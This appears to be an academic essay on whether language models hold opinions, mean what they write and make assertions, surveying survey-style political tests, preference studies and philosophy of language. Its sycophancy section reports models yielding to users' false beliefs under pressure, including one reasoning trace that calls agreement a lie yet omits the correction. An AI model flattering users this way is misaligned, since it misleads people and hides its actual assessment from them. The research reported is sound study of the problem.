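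Consciousness is the most disputed requirement. The case for it is that someone who argues takes one thing to be a reason for another. She notices that a flat fee falls hardest on the cleaner, and she takes this as a reason against the fee. On this view, a system with no experience might put the same sentences in the same order, but it would not take anything as a reason for or against anything else. Similarly, a calculator can print every step of a sum, but nobody says that it has argued for the total.

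However, none of the accounts of argument compared earlier mentions experience. Some require an intention, or someone who offers the reasons, but it is a further claim that only conscious beings can intend something or offer reasons. Suppose a councillor spoke against the charge for years, planning her speeches, answering objections and correcting her figures when they proved wrong, and we then learned that she had never had any experiences. Few people would say that she had never argued against the charge. Anyone who would say so should explain what experience would have added to the connection between her premises and her conclusion.

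The example doesn't show that a model argues, because a model may lack the councillor's planning and responsiveness to criticism as well as her experiences. But researchers can test for planning and responsiveness without knowing whether a model is conscious.

Even if a model were conscious, it might not hold the view in its essay. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, a reply to the comparison of chatbots with fictional characters, points out that nobody thinks Julius Caesar is conscious because a model has put him in a story. If anything is conscious in such a case, it is whatever produces the text. A conscious producer could write both congestion essays without caring about either position, just as a novelist can write a villain's politics without sharing them.

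### Asking a model for its opinions

Researchers have mostly looked for positions that a model holds from one occasion to the next, often using questionnaires designed for people. One of these, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them had used prompts meant to make the models pick one of the four answers.

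Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure and gave the test to ten models, all now old. Four never picked an answer, and a version of GPT-3.5 picked one only once. A version of Mistral 7B answered most often, for 75.8 per cent of the propositions. The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, including a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both versions of GPT-3.5 then answered most of the questions, while both versions of GPT-4 still answered few or none.

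The forced answers also depended on the wording of the request. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten rewordings, its answers conflicted on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's conflicted on 14. Each model's most extreme results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same test in 2020. But both models stayed in the test's left-wing, libertarian quarter under every wording.

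In another experiment, the same two models wrote opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts about each proposition. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test now mostly disagreed. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. This suggests that the models tend to agree in multiple-choice tests, disagree in written pieces, or both, whatever the proposition. If so, some of the apparent reversals of opinion are effects of the format.

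Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, were more optimistic. They used more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, to compare a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, translations, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and related questions on the same topic. Answers to related questions often agree but don't have to. Someone who thinks euthanasia is morally acceptable, for example, will often think it should be legal, but she could consistently reject legalisation.

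Their measure of inconsistency takes the probabilities a model gives to supporting and opposing a topic on each question, finds the distribution closest to all of them, and averages their distances from it. Identical probabilities score 0, and a complete reversal between two answers scores about 0.46. On related questions about controversial American topics, a post-trained version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for 84 people. Despite its average, Llama 3 was almost completely inconsistent on some topics. It scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, compared with 0 on women's rights.

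The comparison with people may overstate the models' consistency. If a model gives "support" a probability of 0.6 on every question, it scores as perfectly consistent, although sampling from those probabilities would produce "oppose" four times in ten. The people gave single answers, so any wavering counted as inconsistency.

This may also help explain why the base version of Llama 3, which scored 0.12, was more consistent than the post-trained version. A base model could give roughly the same mixture of probabilities to every question on a topic because its training documents contain that mixture. It would then consistently reflect the range of opinions in those documents without holding an opinion itself. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for having a value, and they set aside whether models really have beliefs.

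Later work has found that models' general tendencies are stable but their particular answers can change. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on real motions and reworded the request. Small models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable, and the overall political pattern stayed the same for all of them. A concrete motion may leave less room for interpretation than a slogan about free markets. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 disputed issues under several kinds of prompt. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. In the other 98 it changed at least once, sometimes because of the language of the question. The paper's explanation is that a prompt in Turkish probably draws more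 on Turkish documents, which may more often take Turkey's side in its dispute with Greece over islands in the Aegean.

### Coherent preferences, or answers to a forced question?

A set of preferences can be coherent even if some answers vary. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argued this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

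To turn the choices into a ranking, they assumed that the value of each event varies around an average $m$ with variance $v$. For two events, numbered 1 and 2, the probability that the model prefers the first is then

$$p_{12}=\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better event about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted these values to some of the answers and tested whether the fitted values predicted the rest. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models.

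Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the rate was below 1 per cent for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in models as scale increases. Most of the models also had similar political preferences across 150 American policy proposals, which fits the convergence that Kim and colleagues later found in essays.

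Coherence alone is weak evidence for values. A program that always chose the option earlier in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and a ranking would predict its choices perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues found better evidence by asking models open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60 per cent of the time, so the ranking also predicted behaviour in a different format, although it often failed.

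The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently by country, trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of countries with two answer scales. On a four-point scale without a middle option, GPT-4o again showed unequal preferences. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries.

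Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of the way researchers ask. Their result undermines the inference from a forced choice to a "deeply ingrained" bias, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o had no leaning. Many people would say that all lives matter equally and still favour some countries if they had to choose, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model's answers to direct questions might contradict its preferences. The neutral answer could reflect indifference, or it could be a response about human lives that the model learned in post-training.

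*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested how a neutral option affects the agreement between the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract and their choices in specific scenarios. When models could decline to rank two abstract values, their remaining rankings agreed much better with their forced choices in the scenarios, presumably because the neutral option had removed comparisons in which they had little or no preference. But when models could be neutral in the scenarios, many kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the agreement fell to about zero or below. A neutral option can therefore filter out noise in questions about abstract values but hide nearly all the differences in questions about scenarios.

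Giving a model a different task also changes its answers more than rewording the question does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 15 countries in pairs, choosing, for example, which had "better vibes" or was more democratic. The models made each choice either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers tested whether one model's choices on one trait differed between two of these contexts by more than chance would explain. They did in 37 per cent of 300 such comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons.

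All five models favoured countries of the Global South more when writing the video script and countries of the Global North more when they had no task. In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the models' broad ordering of the outcomes held across contexts, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

These results count against a fixed, detailed ranking that a model carries from task to task. It is less clear what they show about whether a model has a point of view at all. A model writing a first-person video script for the user to deliver may reasonably choose what it expects such a speaker to say. But we have no special reason to think that asking the question without a task reveals the model's own preferences, because Trhlik and colleagues found that this behaved like one more context. If a model recommended the congestion charge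 in a school essay and opposed it in a Reddit post, we couldn't decide which was its real opinion by asking again without either setting.

### Giving way to arguments and giving way to people

Someone with a point of view can change her mind. A position that no reason could change would look more like a fixed response than an opinion, so some of the instability in these experiments might be to a model's credit, depending on what caused the change.

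Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models arguments for one side of 30 historical, political and religious questions. Each of the 132 arguments was a single plain sentence. One version of the prompt presented them as a block of text, and another as a conversation in which the model had already agreed with every one. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the majority answer counted as its response.

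The models' answers shifted towards the arguments they read. When asked, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the viewpoint on 3 per cent of the questions without arguments and on 47 per cent after reading the arguments as a block. Agreement with the favoured side did not fall in any setting. Still, most responses across the experiments that had started out negative or neutral stayed that way.

When Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones about other questions, agreement usually fell. He infers that the model had agreed mainly because of the arguments' content, not because it was trying to please the user. He seems right that content mattered, since unrelated arguments should then have little effect. But the relevant arguments, unlike the unrelated ones, also reveal which answer the user would probably like. A model that simply gave the answer the user seemed to favor would react to the swap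 in much the same way. A better test would use equally relevant arguments that differ in quality. If only the good ones increased agreement, that would show that the model was responding to reasons.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's habit of adapting its answers to a user's beliefs or wishes. According to *FIGS* (2026), a 2023 study showed that models adopt users' stated views on factual, political and subjective questions, and later work linked this habit to the human judgements used in training, which tend to reward agreement. *FIGS* also separates acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. For example, a model can say that it understands why a driver resents the charge and still recommend it.

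Sycophancy is easiest to measure when one answer is correct. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used another model to play a user who disagreed for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. The user believed either a stereotype or a false factual claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the user's belief in its own voice, without conditions. The table gives the share of 100 conversations in which the model had collapsed.

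| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of cases in which the model failed to give the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

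Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning traces of models that exposed them. Depending on the model, the correct position was still in the trace in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's trace included a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. But the faithfulness tests showed that a trace need not reveal what produced the answer. The traces do at least suggest that these models had not lost the correct position when they abandoned it in their replies, whereas the final answers alone would have suggested that they had been persuaded.

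Longer conversations don't always make models more compliant. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in the reasoning of five models that work with images as well as text. Under repeated pressure, sycophancy rose in three of them but fell from 37 to 11 per cent in Grok-4.2-Reasoning. Training can also reduce some kinds of deference. The method in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reduced deference by 15 to 17 percentage points when a user suggested an answer in advance, but by no more than 4 when the user challenged the model's answer afterwards.

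Suppose a model opposes the congestion charge only when talking to people who have said they hate it. It has a standpoint in each of those conversations, and any one of them could look like the model expressing an opinion. Comparing its conversations shows that the position belongs to the users.

### Whose position would it be?

When a position does persist, it could belong to one of several things, such as a character the model plays. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds advise against thinking of a model as a single human-like person. Their alternative draws on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer called Janus. As Röttger and colleagues summarise it, a chat assistant is a role-player, or a "superposition" of many possible characters.

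Superposition, a metaphor from physics, means here that the model keeps several possible speakers open at once. Suppose a base model reads a letter that begins "I have driven into the city every day for twenty years". The writer could be a shopkeeper, a nurse on night shifts, or a commuter who has come to support the charge. Each continuation fits some of these writers and excludes others. Two runs from the same opening can produce opposite letters, and neither would give the model's opinion, because each opinion belongs to the speaker the model produced in that run.

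Shanahan has also written about agents that play a distribution of characters at once. Mallory (2023) approaches chatbots through make-believe in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. On such a view, "the assistant opposes the charge" could be true in the same way as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street". We can discuss where Holmes lives, get it wrong and correct each other, even though he doesn't exist.

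Röttger and colleagues point out that Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and that companies train assistants to have particular defaults. If that training succeeded completely, the Assistant character that Marks and colleagues describe would answer every user who hadn't asked for a different character. A steady opinion about road pricing would then be part of the Assistant's character, just as contempt for the police is part of Holmes's character.

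If a model only plays whatever character the prompt suggests, its opinions should vary widely as prompts change, whereas if one character dominates, they should mostly stay the same unless the user asks for someone else. The evidence so far suggests that how much opinions vary depends on the question. Llama 3's opinions were consistent on women's rights but not on euthanasia. Röttger and colleagues likewise place the models they tested between an unlimited superposition and one stable persona, and suggest that better training might make future models steadier. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, by far the most capable model that Trhlik and colleagues tested, was the most sensitive to its task. Greater capability may also make a model better at identifying what a particular kind of writing requires.

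Interpretationists instead hold that a system believes something if ascribing the belief makes good sense of how it behaves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a well-known version of this view. Suppose we say the assistant opposes flat fees. We should then be able to predict what it will say about a fixed broadcasting licence fee or a flat charge for collecting rubbish. If the predictions keep succeeding, an interpretationist has good reason to say that it opposes flat fees, and won't require anything more inside the model to make the opinion real.

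Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models we interact with as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". The prefix lets him discuss the states that explain a model's behaviour without claiming that they are beliefs in the full sense. A quasi-belief about the charge would be enough for the model to hold a position across occasions, but it would not show that the model had a conscious perspective. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the account misses the interesting part of the problem because it leaves out experience. That omission is serious for someone who thinks a view must be conscious, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know whether the assistant will oppose the next flat fee.

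A critic could also object that models behave too erratically to have quasi-beliefs. An interpreter can respond by ascribing narrower ones. For example, "it opposes flat fees when users ask for advice" may predict a model's behavior well where "it opposes flat fees" fails. But each added condition makes the position less like a point of view. If the interpreter needs separate quasi-beliefs for school essays, Reddit posts and angry motorists, she is listing outputs rather than describing an opinion.

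Chalmers attributes the quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation and its memory. He argues that we talk to this entity, not to the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. This fits how companies run assistants, since different machines may compute successive replies in one conversation. It also removes the apparent contradiction between the two congestion essays, because they came from separate conversations and so, on this account, from two different quasi-agents.

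If each conversation is a separate quasi-agent, however, stable opinions look stranger. When a thousand users ask about the charge in separate conversations and nearly all get the answer no, nearly a thousand quasi-agents agree, though none has held the position for longer than its own conversation. The model's parameters persist across conversations and give each quasi-agent the same leaning, much as a family might bring up many children with the same politics. Whether the model has a point of view therefore depends partly on what counts as the speaker. If the speaker is the thread, a stable opinion is one that lasts through the turns of a conversation, and the experiments on pressure test this. If the speaker is the Assistant, a character that appears in every thread, a stable opinion is one that recurs across conversations.

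The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses the term "persisting interlocutor illusion" for the impression that the same companion is present from one exchange to the next. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* disputes his claim that a language model cannot be such a companion. People who agree with Birch can still accept that a model's answers show a steady pattern, but they would deny that the pattern is the opinion of someone the user has got to know.

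Where a position came from doesn't settle who holds it now. People get opinions from parents, teachers and newspapers, and we don't usually say that the opinions therefore belong to someone else. A model's positions also come from other people, since developers chose the training, others wrote the documents, and judges rewarded some answers over others. Mazeika and colleagues even tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on American census data. If the trained model then favours a congestion charge, we might call that the assembly's view, but the model may also hold it. A better reason to deny that the model holds it would be that the position disappears when the question is in Turkish or the user sounds annoyed.

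### Having no view, or a rule against giving one

When asked directly about its politics, an assistant may say that it has none. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 responses in which models had not chosen one of the test's four answers. In 95 of them, the model said that it couldn't express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Of the same 100 responses, 63 argued for both sides and 22 argued for only one. So at least 17 responses disclaimed an opinion and still argued for only one side, which means they took a standpoint without claiming it as the model's own.

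The disclaimer "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" is poor evidence that a model has none. A model can learn the sentence from training, just as Claude learned to explain addition by a method it hadn't used, and would produce it whether or not it had a settled leaning. The disclaimer could still happen to be true.

The two companies' published rules also leave the question open. Taken literally, Anthropic's instructions to Claude Fable 5.1 about one-sided essays presuppose that Claude can agree or disagree with what it writes. But the instructions govern how an essay presents its standpoint, and a company could write them as a precaution without knowing whether Claude has a view to keep out.

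OpenAI's pledge about objectivity concerns something slightly different. An objective assistant should say that a flat fee takes a larger share of a cleaner's wage than of a higher earner's. Whether the city should accept that unfairness for the sake of faster buses is a question about values. A model could answer that question openly or decline to answer it without misrepresenting the facts or presenting them with false balance, so staying neutral on it is a separate choice.

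The way a question is phrased can also make a model respond neutrally. When Cisneros-Velarde asked models to confirm a contested claim by answering "YES" or "NO", they responded neutrally almost every time, whether or not they had read arguments for it. When asked the same question directly, some of these models answered "NO" on most topics. Llama 3.3 70B did so 90 per cent of the time when it had not read any arguments. It is hard to see why a slightly different request would produce so many firm answers if the models were neutral because they had no leaning.

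A neutral reply doesn't necessarily conceal an opinion. Someone who has read neither of two novels can still pick one if you insist, and may pick the same one tomorrow because it has the shorter title. GPT-3.5's contradictory answers to 23 propositions look like choices of that kind. To test whether a model has a position on the congestion charge, researchers could ask for a recommendation in many wordings, languages and tasks, offer "no preference" as an option in some of them, and vary what the user seems to want. If every recommendation the model gave favored the same side, and also predicted its advice about other flat fees, its neutral replies elsewhere would look like a policy of withholding its position. If the recommendations were inconsistent, the model would have no position to withhold.

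## Can a model mean what it writes, assert it and be held to it?

The essay against the congestion charge begins with a sentence about cleaners' wages. If that sentence says nothing, it can't support the conclusion, however relevant it looks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that it does say nothing. Their argument has two premises:

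- Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions.
- Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about words with cases in which one sentence could say two things. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If they are right, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently. Similarly, a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres is tall for his age but short for a human being, and the speaker's intention settles which comparison she is making when she calls him "tall".

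The congestion essays also contain such words. "Charge" can mean a fee or an accusation, and "the centre" could be the centre of any city, but the user's request seems to settle the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention this possibility only in passing, saying that a model's use of "tall" is indeterminate unless it piggybacks on the user's prompt. This exception could be large, since most of what an assistant writes answers somebody's request.

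They think that even words without any obvious ambiguity need a speaker's intentions to have a particular meaning. A written word is a string of marks that could mean anything in some possible language. Its meaning comes from conventions, which vary. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain. A speaker must therefore follow one set of conventions, though not necessarily consciously. It is enough that a thought containing the right concept explains her words, as Sita's thought about the mammal explains why she said "bat".

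### Could a model have such intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that a model can't mean what it writes. A model's tokens often don't match words or meaningful parts of words. The same kind of network can process protein structures or brain scans, so nothing in the network indicates that its numbers stand for language. Training rewards it for predicting tokens. If you ask a New Yorker how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the F train stops and tells you because she wants to help. They say a model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult.

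Another of their reasons is weaker. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the vector that enters the network. Each layer then adds information from the surrounding text, so by the middle of the network the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from the one in a sentence about cricket.

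The rhyme experiments are also awkward for them. When researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line. So an internal state that corresponds to a concept helped to explain what Claude wrote, which resembles their own account of an implicit intention. They could reply that the state tracks the word "rabbit" rather than the animal. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite relevant studies, which found that the internal states of models trained only on text correspond in structure to parts of the real world, such as space and time. Williams and Bayne take this as a sign of some understanding, but correspondence alone doesn't make a state *about* anything.

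Externalists reply that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. In an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it. Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she got his name from people who used it for him. A model also gets its words from people, so on this view "cleaner" in the essay refers to cleaners because the people who wrote the training documents used the word for them.

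Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the point about Lucy but deny that it extends to models. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who said that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same person. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection and replied that the intention required must be very slight, but they admitted they had no clear argument that models can have it. Their reply therefore needs support from the evidence about what happens inside models.

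Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain reference without intentions. They propose that a name used by a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name Muhammad, so on this account a model telling one of them his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer. Cappelen and Dever could perhaps count the customer's file in the prompt as a source of information, though their principle mentions only training.

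Other philosophers hold that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, not from a link to the world. For example, you mean conjunction by "and" if you are willing to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models can acquire some meanings in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND-gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, but 1 and 0 may stand for high and low voltage, or for lights that are on and off. They say the pattern expresses conjunction only if A and B can be true or false, and they deny that a model's sentences can be.

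But Piantadosi and Hill dispute the claim that a model's sentences can't be true or false. On their kind of theory, sentences get their content from the whole web of inferences that connects them, so one can't assume that the sentences A and B have no content and then conclude that "and" has none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have the serious objection that even a very large web might fit many interpretations.

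### What the ants leave out

If the outputs mean nothing, Hattiangadi and Schoubye must explain why the outputs seem to mean so much. In an example they adapt from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Sita's sentence about the bat. The ant hasn't said anything. But even if Sita knows an ant made the trail, she will probably read it as a sentence by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she finds there "ersatz meaning".

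They think that we read chatbots in the same way and can learn from doing so. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and gets the answer that a bat can. She assumes that "bat" means the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. She may well gain knowledge, but not by testimony, since on this account nobody has told her anything.

A chatbot's answers are often correct on their natural reading, whereas the ant's trail formed a sentence by luck, and we have no reason to trust the next one. The chatbot is often correct partly because its answers derive from documents whose writers meant something. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald therefore compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but can make a meaningful copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the copy is meaningful only because the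 copier preserves Carson's text.

They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its documents had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and write the same outputs. They conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier in that community would also make the same copies as ours, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. The better reason to reject the comparison between models and photocopiers is that a model also writes new sentences, rather than only reproducing ones somebody wrote.

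Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a reader of the congestion essays who gives the words their usual English meanings still gets the claim that a flat fee takes a bigger share of a cleaner's wage than of a lawyer's. She can check that claim and decide whether it counts against the charge. She therefore has an argument in Hitchcock's abstract sense, as reasons for or against a target. But on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account the model hasn't asserted anything, so it didn't put that argument forward.

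### Reasons to think that chatbots assert things

To assert a proposition is to present it as true and take responsibility for it. Williams and Bayne begin with three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots can make assertions.

One reason to think that chatbots can make assertions is that their job is to inform people. Developers tune them to be accurate, and people keep using them partly because enough of their answers are true. Another reason is that their outputs seem to come in different modes, such as warning, recommending, asking, quoting or telling a story. People say that a model has "hallucinated" when it gives a false answer to a factual question, but not when it makes up events for a story they requested. They are assuming that the model presented the answer as fact, but not the story. A third reason is that chatbots do, though imperfectly, what we expect of people who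 assert something. They defend what they said, explain their reasons, avoid contradicting it a moment later and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported.

The point about modes suggests that the congestion essays may contain no assertions because the user asked for a case, not for advice. A human who wrote the same essays might not have asserted their conclusions either. A better test of whether a model can assert something is its answer to a neutral question, such as "Should the city introduce a congestion charge?"

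Williams and Bayne then set out four objections. The *understanding* objection is that you must understand a sentence to assert it, and a system that has only processed text cannot understand words such as "red" or "sad".

According to the *attitudes* objection, understanding a sentence isn't enough to assert it. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone understands the sentence but doesn't assert it. To assert it, she must intend to say it and be capable of believing or disbelieving it. Williams and Bayne cite Reto Gubelmann in connection with this objection. He argued in 2024 that speech acts are beyond language models "for now", and he also points to their lack of interests of their own. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) reports another paper in which Gubelmann grounds the meaning of words in a community's norms for using them, which models can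 in principle learn from traces in their training data. The two positions are compatible, because a model could write meaningful sentences without performing any speech act with them.

The *mentalizing* objection is that a speaker must think about what her listener is thinking. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, she intends the listener to believe something, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises this. The *normativity* objection is that assertion has rules, as chess does, and that nobody can make a move in a game whose rules don't apply to them.

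### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, develop the objection about norms. They require an asserter to produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are. A base model's outputs don't have that function, but the outputs of a model tuned for correctness may. They also require that the people it deals with can sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that this takes three things:

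- The listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots might be sensitive to their credibility, because people's judgements of accuracy shaped them in training. But they argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Users can keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their complaints, but it would be odd to say that it asserts the room is at twenty degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. It has no interests that a bad reputation could damage. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require consciousness, or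 at least caring about something, and they see little reason to attribute either to the chatbots of the time.

A dying man who tells his daughter where he hid the money has asserted something, though he has no reputation left to protect. So we should not read their requirement as saying that every assertion puts something at risk. They can reply that he is still the kind of being that can be worse off for losing people's trust. Companies are a harder case because they can lose money by misleading customers but aren't conscious, though their owners and staff are. If that is enough for a company to assert things, perhaps a model could assert things on the company's behalf.

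### Assertion by proxy, in fiction or in part

Philip Nickel similarly proposed in 2013 that a chatbot speaks for somebody else. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She speaks the words, but the request is his and he is responsible for it.

Williams and Bayne object that ordinary chatbot conversations have no obvious candidate for the father's role. If a chatbot argues against the congestion charge, nobody at the company decided that it should, and the user only asked a question. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a clearer case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind them. Similarly, a city could put a chatbot on its website and tell residents to rely on it. If the chatbot said that nurses were exempt from the charge, a nurse who was charged anyway could fairly complain that the city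 had told her she was exempt. But outputs can be attributed in this way only to somebody who has endorsed them in advance.

Butlin and Viebahn have another objection, which Williams and Bayne endorse. Someone who reads out another person's statement only relays it, whereas a spokesperson who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her employer believes, and we can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot composes its answers, so it seems closer to the spokesperson, but then it needs the abilities that the proxy account was supposed to make unnecessary. The city would still be responsible, though, because it can bind itself to whatever its chatbot produces even if the chatbot asserts nothing.

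Mallory's fictionalism avoids the need for a principal. On his account, we treat a chatbot as a prop in a game of make-believe, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine, so it asserts things only within our game. Williams and Bayne object that he sees no deep difference between a chatbot's speech and a calculator's, except that the chatbot is a better prop. A chatbot, unlike a calculator, may find its own mistake when you tell it that an answer can't be right. Williams and Bayne also point out that Mallory compares this make-believe to scientific modelling. If talk of a chatbot's assertions is fictional only in the way that a scientific model is, it is unclear how fictional assertion differs from literal assertion.

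Cappelen and Dever suspect that existing theories of assertion are "too anthropocentric" because they build in accidental features of human communication. Gvoždiak has a similar complaint about theories in Grice's tradition and prefers ones that treat language use as a kind of optimisation. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever would have to supply a better theory of assertion, which they haven't done. That is fair, but the charge of anthropocentrism seems right at least about mentalizing. Williams and Bayne themselves cite evidence that adults often talk without elaborate reasoning about each other's minds, so Grice's three intentions may be too demanding for people as well.

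Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler may say "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo, though she may have only some of his abilities. Williams and Bayne argue that most of the objections show only that chatbots have those abilities in part. A blind person can partly grasp the concept of red, and perhaps a model can too. As evidence of something like belief, they cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns inside two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Altering these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. The evidence for mentalizing was weaker, since models' performance on tests of it in 2023 and 2024 was brittle. The self-calibrating thermometer doesn't qualify as a proto-asserter because it can't defend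 a reading or do most of the other things that asserters do.

Green and Michel reject this kind of answer because they doubt that anyone can perform part of a speech act, and they have a point. The abilities behind assertion plainly come in degrees, and when a toddler says "zoo!", there is usually a parent nearby who can confirm it. But a user who reads that nurses are exempt wants to know whether she can rely on it and who will put things right if it is false, and "to some extent" doesn't help her much.

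One could also give up the word "assertion" and say that chatbots make "quasi-assertions". Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, takes this suggestion seriously. Travellers learn from an airport loudspeaker that a flight is late, whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. The announcer's beliefs and intentions may therefore play no role in how they come to know this, and denying that the computer asserts would then settle only a question of terminology.

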